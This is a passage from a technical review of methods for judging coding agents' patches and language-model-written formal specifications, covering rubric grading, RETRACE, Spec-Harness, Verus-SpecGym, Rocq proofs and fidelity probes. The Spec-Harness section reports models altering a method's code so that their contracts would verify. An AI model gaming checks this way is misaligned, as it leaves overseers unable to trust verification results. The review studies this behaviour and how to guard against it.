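The disagreements are more informative, because the hidden tests miss some faults that a good specification should catch. In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when a user trimmed the margins while saving a figure that contained a smaller inset plot. A patch from Qwen3-32B stopped the crash by reporting that the inset had zero size. The patch passed the hidden tests, but it would make matplotlib ignore the inset when working out the layout. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, and the patch scored low.

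Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 label the rubric's judgements on 100 issues as useful or not. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 labelled 54% of the failed criteria useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It labelled the other 46% not useful, for example because they required one particular fix or repeated another criterion. People drew up the categories, but GPT-5 applied them and had also graded the patches. It could consult the reference patch and hidden tests, which should help, but the 54% is a rough estimate because its labels may share errors with its grades.

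Some criteria in the published examples are unsound in the sense of the previous section, because they can reject correct behaviour. One rubric is for an issue in which matplotlib could not save a figure's data after a user had aligned its labels. Its first relevant criterion requires a change to the file figure.py, while another allows a fix either there or in the class Grouper, which is in a different file. The patch in the example changed only Grouper, so it could not satisfy the first of these criteria, although it passed the hidden tests. A rubric for a Django issue confines the change to lines 1218–1230 of a particular file.

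The human-written reference patches, a further check on the rubrics, scored 0.82 on average against Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and 0.67 against Qwen3-32B's. Some of the lost points may reflect real flaws in the patches, but Raghavendra and colleagues found that the rubrics were often stricter than the developers about where to make a change. This is understandable, since an agent that has just worked out one way to fix a bug will tend to write criteria that describe that fix.

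A later benchmark, *SWE Atlas* (2026), includes answering questions about code, writing tests and restructuring code. It tested how consistently models grade by having three of them grade the same answers on 1,306 rubric items. Their agreement was between 0.74 and 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two models agreed with human graders about as closely, at 0.78 and 0.84. These figures show that graders usually read a criterion the same way. Graders would agree just as closely on a clearly worded criterion that was wrong, such as the one about lines 1218–1230.

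Evidence on the criteria themselves is less reassuring, though it comes from other kinds of task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, cites an experiment on 1,147 hard comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judging accuracy by an average of 27%. In another experiment it cites, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for judges from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. Nobody has shown that the same happens with patches, where the repository gives the rubric writer more information. Finding out would require people to inspect the criteria, which *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) makes easier by releasing its rubrics, prompts and the verdict on each criterion.

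### Inferring the problem from the patch

*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents RETRACE, a system that works in the opposite direction, inferring from a finished patch what problem it would solve. To avoid circularity, it compares this description with the original issue.

First, in the forward reconstruction, a model reads the issue and the agent's trajectory, but not the patch, and sets out the evidence, the reasoning and the intended repair. In the backward reconstruction, the model reads the patch and the trajectory, with the issue and any explicit restatement of it removed, and describes the problem that the patch appears to address. This description is compared with the issue and rated "same", "partial" or "different", with a list of disagreements. Finally, the model checks the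 patch against the intended repair and decides whether to submit it or send it back with a plan for revision. The cycle repeats until the model submits the patch or reaches a limit on revisions.

Suppose a patch for the QDP issue made astropy skip any line it couldn't recognise. The crash would disappear, but the comparison should expose the mismatch, because the backward description would say that unknown lines should not stop the reader, whereas the issue says that lower-case commands should work. A patch that fixed the commands but not the NO marker would probably get the verdict "same", because the issue never mentions the marker and the backward check can't supply requirements missing from the issue.

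Li and colleagues tested RETRACE with two agents, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, on issues from SWE-bench Verified. They compared it with each agent alone and with Self-Refine, in which the model that wrote the patch reviews it against the issue and revises it up to three times.

| Agent and model | Issues | Agent alone | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
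| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

On mini-SWE-agent, ordinary self-review made the results slightly worse, so RETRACE's gain there comes from more than giving the model another look. On OpenHands with GPT-5-mini, however, RETRACE resolved 23 more issues than the agent alone, while Self-Refine resolved 19 more. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the four-issue difference could be due to chance.

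Li and colleagues also tested the parts separately, using mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5-mini on 120 issues. The agent alone resolved 60, each direction by itself resolved 68, and the full system resolved 73. They point out that the full system resolved seven issues that neither direction resolved alone. But the two directions had resolved 74 different issues between them, so the full system missed eight of those. Each direction seems to help, but the benefit of combining them is less certain.

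RETRACE is presented as independent because the model doesn't see the issue during the backward reconstruction. This removes one source of bias, since a reviewer who knows what a patch is supposed to do can easily read that purpose into it. But the trajectory still reveals much of the issue indirectly, because the files the agent searched, the functions it inspected and the reasons it gave all follow from its reading of the issue. Comments in the patch can also reveal its purpose. The matplotlib patch that gave the inset zero size, for example, has a comment saying that this avoids errors during tight layout, which is nearly what the bug report says. If such clues lead the model to describe the problem the agent meant to solve, the description will match the issue even when the patch doesn't solve it. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by having the model follow the patch wherever it conflicts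 with the trajectory.

The same model also writes the patch, describes it and compares the description with the issue, so it may misread the issue the same way each time. Withholding the issue also does little if the model has memorised it and can recall it from the code. Li and colleagues suggest using a different model as the verifier, which would make shared errors less likely. It would also be useful to test backward reconstruction from the patch alone, with the comments removed. Without these experiments, RETRACE's results support the method as a way to revise patches but don't show how independent its verdicts are.

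### Accepting a patch

The best of 16 patches may still not be good enough to use. For 48.6% of issues, all 16 of Qwen3-32B's patches failed the hidden tests, so the one ranked highest by the rubric failed too. Overall, the highest-ranked patch failed on 59.4% of issues.

With a cut-off score, the system could reject every patch if none scored high enough. Averaged over possible cut-offs, about 72% of Qwen3-32B's patches that score above the cut-off pass the hidden tests, compared with 22.6% of all its patches. This would be a useful filter, but at a typical cut-off more than a quarter of the patches it accepted would still fail.

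SpecRover's reviewer accepted or rejected patches for 119 Lite issues. Of the 119 patches, 42 were correct. The reviewer accepted 52, of which 26 were correct, so the share of correct patches rose from 35% before review to 50% among those accepted. It accepted 62% of the correct patches and 34% of the incorrect ones. RETRACE also ends with a decision, but Li and colleagues report only the final resolution rates. With GPT-5-mini on the full benchmark, 184 of the final patches failed the hidden tests, and they don't report how many of those RETRACE had approved.

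A trial at Google got better results with rubrics that developers had refined. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of models used as judges, the trial covered 115 patches for bugs that automatic fault detectors had found in Google's own code. A model judged each patch valid or invalid against the refined rubric. Human raters agreed with 80% of its valid verdicts and 94% of its invalid ones. These figures exclude the 30% of patches on which the raters disagreed with one another, which are probably the ones where a project would most want help.

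Except in the Google trial, correctness in these results mostly means passing the hidden tests, which makes accepting code look safer than it is. Ruan and colleagues manually compared SpecRover's 93 test-passing patches on SWE-bench Lite with the developers' fixes. They judged only 56 equivalent, though some of the other 37 may be valid alternatives.

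## Measurements of the specifications themselves

A resolution rate measures the quality of a specification only indirectly. Several studies from 2026 measure it directly, using expert-written reference specifications, tests with known answers, mutations (small deliberate errors) and questions about what the code does. In their main experiments, the code is correct, absent or itself the standard, so the results show how well models describe behaviour when there is no faulty code to mislead them.

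### Contracts that pass because they require nothing

The simplest grade is whether a verifier can prove that the code meets the specification. In *Spec-Harness* (2026, first released in April and revised in October), Misu, Lopes and colleagues tested how useful this grade is. They took 782 small Java methods from two benchmarks, SpecGenBench and FormalBench, and replaced the class and method names so that a model couldn't guess the purpose from them. Six models wrote contracts in the Java Modeling Language, a notation for preconditions and postconditions, using prompts and repair loops from three earlier systems. Two older tools that don't use language models, Daikon and Houdini, also generated contracts. Houdini fills templates to produce a large set of candidate conditions, then deletes those that the verifier disproves.

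The verifier, OpenJML, accepted 14,936 contracts, but 22.7% of them had no postcondition. In more than half of those cases, the model had returned the method without any contract, so OpenJML had nothing to disprove. One combination of prompt and model reached a verification rate of 38.5% on FormalBench entirely in this way.

In 5.6% of the accepted contracts, the model had also changed the program, usually the body of the method. Suppose a method returns an unsorted list and the model writes a postcondition requiring a sorted one. OpenJML should reject the contract. If the model also adds a line that sorts the list, OpenJML can prove the contract, but the proof applies to the changed method instead of the original. Misu and colleagues therefore compare the returned code with the original and give a contract zero if they differ by more than harmless additions such as annotations. Any system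 that checks patches needs the same safeguard, because a model that can edit the patch while writing its specification can make the two agree.

### Scoring preconditions and postconditions separately

Spec-Harness, a tool by Misu and colleagues, measures specifications against the original method. For each task it selects five inputs on which the method works, with their outputs, and where possible some inputs on which the method fails, such as an empty array. Like Lahiri's 2024 tool, it also alters each output in up to five ways. It calculates four scores from these inputs and outputs.

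| Score | Share of checks in which the contract | A low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition correctness | Accepts an input on which the method works | The precondition is too strong |
| Precondition completeness | Rejects an input on which the method fails | The precondition is too weak |
| Postcondition correctness | Accepts a real output | The postcondition is wrong or too strong |
| Postcondition completeness | Rejects an altered output | The postcondition is too weak |

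The scores are separate because one contract can need weakening in one part and strengthening in another. One of the methods swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. OpenJML accepted a model's contract for this method, although both the precondition and the postcondition were faulty. The precondition was too strong because it excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition was too weak because it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it would have accepted "Q" for "b", and it set no condition on the result for any other character.

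FormalBench's own measure mutates the code and counts how often verification then fails. This contract scored 0.36, which shows that something is missing but not what. Removing the unnecessary precondition fixed one of the contract's two faults but raised the score only to 0.39.

The measures also treat failed proofs differently. Spec-Harness replaces the body of the method with one fixed input and output, then uses OpenJML to try to prove that the contract accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds within five minutes, Spec-Harness leaves that check out of the score. FormalBench's measure counts every failed verification as a caught error. In a sample of 55 contracts, only 27% of its catches came from a postcondition that ruled out the faulty code, and the rest were timeouts and other failures. FormalBench's measure still matched human ratings of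 completeness better than Spec-Harness did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.45. A single number seems reasonable for ranking contracts, but it gives little help in repairing them.

With ψ for the precondition and φ for the postcondition, Spec-Harness tests the postcondition in the form

ψ(input) ⇒ φ(input, output).

If the precondition excludes an input, this condition holds whatever the output is, so excluding valid inputs can't lower postcondition correctness. It does lower precondition correctness. It also lowers postcondition completeness, because the contract no longer rejects altered outputs for those inputs. OpenJML verified Houdini's contracts for 94.2% of SpecGenBench, the highest rate of any method. But OpenJML never disproves a candidate precondition, so Houdini keeps them all, including ones that contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts that had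 a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, and the proof succeeded because no valid case was left to check.

Across all methods, 65.2% of the verified contracts scored at least 0.75 on postcondition correctness, 40.1% did so on completeness, and 35.6% did so on both. These figures include zeros for the 25.7% of contracts that had no postcondition or came with altered code. Among the rest, nearly nine in ten reached 0.75 on correctness and a little over half reached it on completeness. So when models described correct code, their postconditions more often required too little than required something false.

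Two PhD students rated 100 of the contracts without seeing the scores. Their judgement of whether a contract was adequate matched the result of applying the 0.75 threshold in 67 cases. Most of the mismatches involved preconditions that reject valid inputs. Spec-Harness doesn't cover exceptions or what else a method may change, both of which matter in real projects.

### Executing specifications on contest problems

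*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written problem instead of code, which is closer to working from an issue. Its 581 problems come from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each one, an agent writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. The agent gets documentation, a worked example and three sample tests, and it can run Verus on its drafts until it has spent $2.50 or 75 minutes.

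The hidden tests include Codeforces's official tests and "hacks", which are inputs that contestants wrote to break solutions that had already passed the official tests. If Codeforces ruled a hack invalid, the precondition should reject it. If the hack was valid but the hacked program gave a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. These wrong answers come from real programs, unlike random changes to an output, which Lahiri had warned may look nothing like real mistakes.

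Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the tests with a simple search. The task is to return the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. For 20 in [10,20,20,20,30], the answer is 1. A postcondition that only requires the returned position to contain 20 would also accept 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the last would reject the list, although it is sorted. The actual problems are harder, with an average of about 234 tests each, and an agent succeeds only if its specification gives the right result on every one. (Agarwal and colleagues use the words "sound" and "complete" the other way round.)

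A Verus specification is a logical statement, so a computer can't normally run it. The grader first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the test or that it rejects it. If it can't prove either, it translates the specification into Rust and runs that. For example, a condition on every position from 0 to n becomes a loop over those positions. The translation works only when such ranges are finite and the translator supports the features the specification uses. For at least 86% of the problems, one of the tested models produced a specification that ran and passed every test, so the method works for most of the benchmark.

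Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% without the tests that a specification should reject, because on about 19% of the problems its specification accepted every correct case but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer.

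Some failures were subtle. One problem guarantees that all but at most one of the rectangles share a common point, and both Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex left this guarantee out of the precondition. Correct code can then fail verification, because it may not work on the inputs that the guarantee rules out. Another problem asks for four sticks that form the best rectangle by a certain ratio, and one faulty specification accepted rectangles that were not the best. On a third problem, Gemini wrote such a complicated postcondition that it rejected correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

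These failures don't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and also had a recorded coding attempt. Each problem has a single right answer per input. The model solved 153 of them in Python. An agent may therefore write a good patch but a poor specification for the same task.

GPT-5.3-Codex also cannot reliably review its own specifications. When it reviewed 191 that compiled but had failed a test, it approved 49 (about 26%).

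### Reference specifications and failed proofs

Comparing a specification exactly with an expert's requires proving that both accept the same outputs for every possible input. The benchmark CLEVER requires such proofs along with verified code. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports a success rate of 0.621% on CLEVER. Because nearly all attempts fail, the result reveals little about which specifications were wrong.

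Yang and colleagues wrote and reviewed reference specifications for all 164 tasks in HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises, which took several person-weeks. They then graded the models' specifications on tests instead of trying to prove them equivalent to the references. Each model received the description of the task and a correct Python solution, and wrote a specification in Rocq, a proof assistant. Rocq checks proofs, but a person or a model usually has to supply them. The grading has four steps:

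1. Rocq checks that the specification is well formed.
2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview tries to prove that it accepts one correct pair of input and output.
3. Gemini tries to prove the same for all the other correct pairs. The tasks have 756 pairs each on average.
4. Gemini considers ten wrong outputs, which come from mutated versions of the Python solution. If it thinks that the specification accepts one, it tries to prove so, and a successful proof fails the specification.

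The table shows how many of the 164 specifications remained after each of the first three steps.

| Writer | Well formed | First pair proved | All pairs proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 |
| Human experts | – | 124 | 50 |

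Yang and colleagues conclude that the main failure is invalid Rocq, such as invented syntax or mismatched types, rather than a wrong idea of what the program should do. This clearly fits the older models. For example, 151 of DeepSeek-V3.1's 162 failures came at the first step, writing a well-formed specification. The conclusion fits Gemini 3 Pro Preview less well, because only 36 of its 118 failures came at that step. In the other 82, the specification was well formed but Gemini could not complete the proofs.

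Those 82 failures are hard to interpret, because Gemini also failed to complete the proofs for 114 of the experts' specifications. Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is reliable, but a failed one may reflect a bad specification or a weak prover. So at least 46 of Gemini's specifications accept all the correct pairs, and the true number may be much higher. Both that figure and the experts' 50 depend heavily on the prover, so their closeness doesn't show that Gemini's specifications are nearly as good as the experts'. The style of a specification also affects whether Gemini can complete the proof. The experts used executable recursive definitions in about 40% of their specifications, and Gemini completed fewer proofs when Yang and colleagues removed these definitions.

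The fourth step eliminated no specification from any model. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications which pass so many tests are usually precise. That is plausible for short exercises, but ten wrong outputs are few, and Gemini attempts a proof only after it flags a possible problem. If Gemini misses errors as often as GPT-5.3-Codex did when judging its own specifications, some weak specifications will pass this step.

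### Assertions inside a program

An assertion can also describe the state of a program partway through. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, July 2026) uses the example of merging overlapping intervals, which works only if the list is first sorted by starting point. A faulty program might sort by end point instead, leaving [10,20] ahead of [1,100]. An assertion after the sort that each interval starts no earlier than the one before would catch the error. An assertion that the list has at least zero elements would never catch anything, and an assertion before the merge that no intervals overlap would fail on correct runs.

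Le-Anh and colleagues gave each model a problem and a correct program and asked it to insert such assertions. They measured three things:

- Validity is the share of assertions that can run.
- Correctness is the share of tests reaching an assertion in which it always holds. An assertion that no test reaches scores zero.
- Completeness is the share of mutated programs that the assertion rejects, counting only mutations on earlier lines that could affect it.

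Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model family from 2024, were tested on 150 recent Codeforces problems before and after training on the task.

| Model | Validity | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 |
| 14B | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 |
| 32B | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 |

Before training, most of the 32B model's assertions ran, but they caught only about a quarter of the mutations. To build the training data, another model wrote assertions for correct programs, then revised them based on which assertions failed and which mutations went undetected. Le-Anh and colleagues kept an annotated program only if every assertion held in all the tests that reached it and every assertion they could test on mutations rejected at least 90% of those mutations.

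This training greatly improved completeness, but false alarms remain a problem. For example, if 81% of a model's assertions were right and their errors were independent, a correct program with five assertions would have about a 35% chance of passing them all. The 7B model's assertions would raise many more false alarms, though after training they caught more mutations than the 32B model's.

Training on mutations may also teach a model to catch mutations in particular. A second experiment used bugs from contestants' own submissions and asked the models to judge whether programs were correct. With evidence from the assertions, the 14B model's score rose from 0.283 to 0.384 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This improvement is much smaller than the gain in completeness.

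### Questions about a specification in prose

In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) test a requirements document by asking questions, because it can't be run. They work at Amazon on replacing old business software. In that work, developers often recover the requirements from the existing code. "Fidelity" means agreement with that code, whether or not the code does what anybody wanted.

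In each probe, a model first reads the code and writes a question, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, along with its answer. In some versions, a program analysis first picks out a fact, and the model only words the question. Next, a model answers the question from the specification alone. A separate model call then compares the two answers. If the code gives a 15% discount and the specification gives 20%, the result is a contradiction. If the specification doesn't cover the case, the result is a gap. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the answers agree.

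The contradictions and gaps also guide revisions. Erata and colleagues started from existing specifications for 15 programs in CardDemo, a sample credit-card application written in COBOL. They revised the specifications seven times, using new questions each time, and scored every version on 911 questions that the reviser never saw. Fidelity rose from 0.59 to 0.89, while contradictions fell from 120 to 46 and gaps from 256 to 59. Giving the reviser the source code without questions raised fidelity only to 0.82.

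Progress levelled off because each revision also broke things. If a revision repairs a share π of the failing answers and spoils a share r of the agreeing ones, fidelity changes from F to

(1 − r)F + π(1 − F),

and it stops rising when F = π ÷ (π + r). In the last revision of 13 of the programs, π was 0.373 and r was 0.029, which gives a limit of 0.93, almost exactly where fidelity already was. That revision repaired 19 answers and spoiled 21.

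An expert then checked samples against the source code, with AI-prepared assessments to hand.

| What the expert checked | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | 119 of 120 |
| Verdicts on the initial specification | 93 of 120 |
| Verdicts on the final specification | 109 of 120 |
| Edits to the specification | 25 of 30 |

The other five edits each introduced a false claim. The answers drawn from the code were very reliable, but the grading was much less so. The verdicts' error rate fell between the two versions, so part of the rise in fidelity could come from more accurate grading rather than better documents.

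The score also depends on how the questions are worded. For the same 90 facts, the answers agreed 22.2% of the time when the questions followed a fixed template and 44.4% when a model phrased them in business language. The comparison is deliberately lenient, so a specification with only the requirement that a limit be checked can count as agreeing with code that sets an exact limit. That makes sense for a summary, but it accepts requirements so weak that a wrong patch could satisfy them.

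Five specialists reviewed 24 problems the probes reported. A majority confirmed 15 as defects and rejected seven, and the vote tied on the other two. Official documentation for the database Redis scored only 0.58, mostly because of missing details, some of which it was never meant to include.

Fidelity probes take their answers from the code, so a specification that accurately describes a bug scores well. The probes could help confirm a specification's description of the behavior a patch must preserve, but not of the behavior it must change.

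### What each measure misses

Each measure overlooks some faults and marks down some good specifications.

| Measure | Standard | Faults it can miss | Good specifications it can mark down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification alone | The code | Empty contracts, impossible preconditions | Ones that are hard to prove |
| Spec-Harness | Five real outputs per task, altered outputs, failing inputs | Errors on other inputs, exceptions, side effects | Some that involve rounding or changes to an array in place |
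| Verus-SpecGym | Official tests and hacks | Errors that no test touches | Ones that the grader can neither prove nor run |
| Rocq proofs on HumanEval | Correct pairs, ten wrong outputs | Weaknesses that the prover overlooks | Ones that are hard to prove |
| Inline assertions | Correct runs, mutated programs | Bugs unlike the mutations | Assertions that no test reaches |
| Fidelity probes | Answers drawn from the code | Vague requirements, bugs in the code | Documents that omit details on purpose |

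These differences can outweigh any difference between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.8% on contest problems and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 28% on mostly simpler exercises are weak evidence of how the two models compare. One test let the agent run a verifier on its drafts and could execute the finished specification, while the other counted every unfinished proof as a failure.

All of these measures except the fidelity probes apply to a single function or a short program, so they don't test task coverage across a project. Specifications failed most often on that property in the *SWE-Proof* audit.

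### Progress between models

Newer models are better at writing valid Rocq. In Yang and colleagues' study, the share of specifications that were well formed rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 67% for GPT-5, and from 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60% for Claude 4.5 Opus. More of the newer models' specifications also passed every step, but the proofs are difficult, so the pass rate doesn't show how much the content improved. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so its finding that syntax is the main obstacle may no longer hold.

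The available measurements don't show whether models are getting better at writing inline assertions. Le-Anh and colleagues measured only Qwen2.5-Coder, so their completeness result of 0.26 can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models. Agarwal and colleagues tested much newer models, but all from about the same time, so their results don't show a trend.

Better tools can also raise the scores of a single model. On SpecGenBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced verified contracts with adequate postconditions for 44% of tasks when it used the prompts of an earlier system, SpecGen. It reached 52% in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with direct access to OpenJML, and 62% when it could also see its Spec-Harness scores while it worked. With the same feedback, OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, improved from 60% to 75%, and from 25% to 41% on a sample from FormalBench. Misu and colleagues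 graded the final contracts on tests that the agents had not seen, so these gains don't come from fitting the feedback.

However, stronger contracts are harder to prove. With the feedback, the share of Claude Code's contracts that OpenJML could verify fell from 86% to 74% on SpecGenBench and from 68% to 45% on the FormalBench sample. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a contract that reached the target scores but OpenJML could not verify it.

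## Tests in which the code is wrong or is trained against the specification

A model that writes specifications can do well on correct code by simply restating it. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 1,000 or more, and its code compares the total with "≥ 1,000". Restating the code gives a postcondition that is right, detailed and easy to prove. But if the programmer typed "> 1,000" by mistake, the restated postcondition wrongly excludes orders of exactly 1,000. A verifier will prove that postcondition too, so the faulty code passes. Spec-Harness scores would not reveal that the model is restating the code, because they compare a contract with what the method actually does.

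Faulty code should fail verification against a faithful specification. If it passes, something is wrong with the specification.

### Postconditions for real Java bugs

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, ran an early test on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from 17 Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the fixed code and tests that distinguish the two. GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, wrote postconditions for 840 methods that developers had changed to fix 525 of the bugs. The models saw the comments documenting each method but never the bug report, and in one of two settings they also saw the faulty code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in every test of the fixed code and failed in at least one test of the faulty code.

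One of the bugs made a command-line library produce lines of text that were too long. The method's comment gives the number of characters per line. GPT-4 turned this into a postcondition that no line may exceed that width, and the postcondition caught the bug.

Across both models and both settings, the postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs. GPT-4 caught 47 when it saw the faulty code and 35 when it didn't. So seeing the code can help even when it is wrong, probably because the comments leave a lot out and a usable assertion has to refer to the project's own classes and functions.

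This count is generous because each model wrote ten postconditions per method in each setting, and a single success was enough. At best, 39% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled and held on the fixed code. A developer without the fixed code could not have told whether a postcondition failed because the code had a bug or because the postcondition was wrong.

Lee and Heo (2026) ran a similar test in *Expecto*, with one specification per method. In their system, a model outlines the specification and then defines each part separately, while a solver checks the drafts for contradictions. They tried it on 501 methods from 336 Defects4J bugs. For 42 methods, the specification accepted the correct behaviour in the tests and detected the bug, compared with 6 and 14 for two prompts from the earlier study. One of the 42 methods counts the ways to choose k items from n, and it gave wrong answers when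 the numbers grew too large for the computer's integers. Expecto's specification defined the exact count, whereas the specification from one of the older prompts required only a result of at least 1.

For another 401 methods, Expecto's specification accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug. Some of these misses may not be due to flaws in the specification, because a bug can involve several methods and may not be visible in all of them.

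### A benchmark of correct and faulty programs

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most direct evidence on what models do when they can't assume that the code is right. The study used 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 C programs that people had written to solve them, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Wang and colleagues rewrote the programs to take input as function arguments and return output as a value, then re-ran the contest's tests to check that the behaviour had not changed. The programs average 33 lines.

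GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote contracts for the programs in ACSL, a specification language for C. Each contract contained a precondition, a postcondition and the intermediate facts that a proof needs, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. Frama-C, a verifier for C, worked out which conditions had to hold and passed them to two automatic solvers. A program passed only if the solvers proved every condition within 30 seconds, so it also failed if a condition was true but too hard for them to prove.

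### Correct programs and the rhombus

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of input for the 500 correct programs. The table shows the share of programs that passed with each kind. The function signature, in the last row, gives only the function's name and the types of its inputs and output.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 14.8% | 36.6% | 16.8% | 22.7% |
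| Requirement and code | 14.6% | 25.2% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Requirement and function signature | 8.2% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 9.3% |

The models produced the most provable specifications when nobody had told them what the program was for. In one problem that shows why, the program must return the number of cells in a rhombus of order n. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous rhombus, so the numbers are 1, 5, 13 and so on. The correct program calculates 2n(n − 1) + 1.

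From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved it immediately, since it repeats the only line of the program. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it followed the definition instead:

r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2.

It then required the program to return r(n). The two versions agree, because 2n(n − 1) + 1 also grows by 4(n − 1) from order n − 1 to order n. But proving that they agree for every n takes induction, which means showing that the formula holds for order 1 and that if it holds for one order, it holds for the next. The solvers couldn't do this automatically, so the correct program failed.

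Now suppose the programmer had written 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 13 for order 2 instead of 5. A postcondition copied from the code would contain the same mistake, so the program would pass. The postcondition based on the definition would expose the bug, even though it scores worse on the correct program.

Loops make the proofs much harder. With code alone, 61% of specifications passed for programs without branches or loops, compared with 5% for programs with nested loops.

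### Faulty programs

Wang and colleagues gave the models the requirement and the code for each of the 903 faulty programs, without telling them that the code was wrong. A specification can fail a faulty program for the wrong reason, so they also tested each specification by running the program on up to 40 inputs, favouring inputs that produce a wrong answer. A tool stopped the program whenever it violated the specification. They sorted the specifications using these runs and Frama-C's verdict.

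| Class | What it is meant to capture | Frama-C's verdict | Result of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Describes the requirement | Fail | Accepts fewer than 60% of the wrong answers |
| Wrong | Describes something else | Fail | Accepts at least 60% of the wrong answers |
| Weak | Demands too little to expose the bug | Pass | Accepts at least 60% of the wrong answers and rejects at most 10% of the right ones |
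| Misled | Treats the faulty behaviour as intended | Pass | Any other result |
| Other | Unclear | Either | Too few runs worked, or too many timed out |

The misled and weak specifications together are the false approvals, in which Frama-C passes a faulty program.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactically valid | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Correct | 222 | 235 | 219 |
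| Wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Other | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| False approvals, as a share of valid specifications | 83 of 490 (16.9%) | 33 of 727 (4.5%) | 69 of 513 (13.5%) |

With each model, only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs received a specification classed as correct. Among the false approvals, 111 specifications were misled and 74 were weak. Misled specifications are more troublesome for a reviewer because they present the bug as a requirement, whereas weak ones leave something out.

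Wang and colleagues stress that GPT-5.5 wrote only a few more correct specifications than the smaller model. But GPT-5.5's low rate of false approvals matters more for deciding which patches to accept. The rate could be low because its specifications are hard to prove, which would block good code too. Programs without branches or loops help to settle this, since Frama-C can prove most specifications for such programs when the code is correct. The table shows how many of the valid specifications passed.

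| Model | Correct programs | Faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 of 41 (71%) | 29 of 67 (43%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 of 46 (67%) | 9 of 71 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 27 of 41 (66%) | 22 of 72 (31%) |

GPT-5.5 seems better than the other two models at telling correct programs from faulty ones. With those two, a large share of even the simplest faulty programs passed. False approvals were much rarer for programs with nested loops, at 5 of 424 valid specifications, but Frama-C also passed only 6 of 230 for correct programs of that kind. The overall rates of false approval are therefore low partly because Frama-C proves so little, and they could rise as provers improve.

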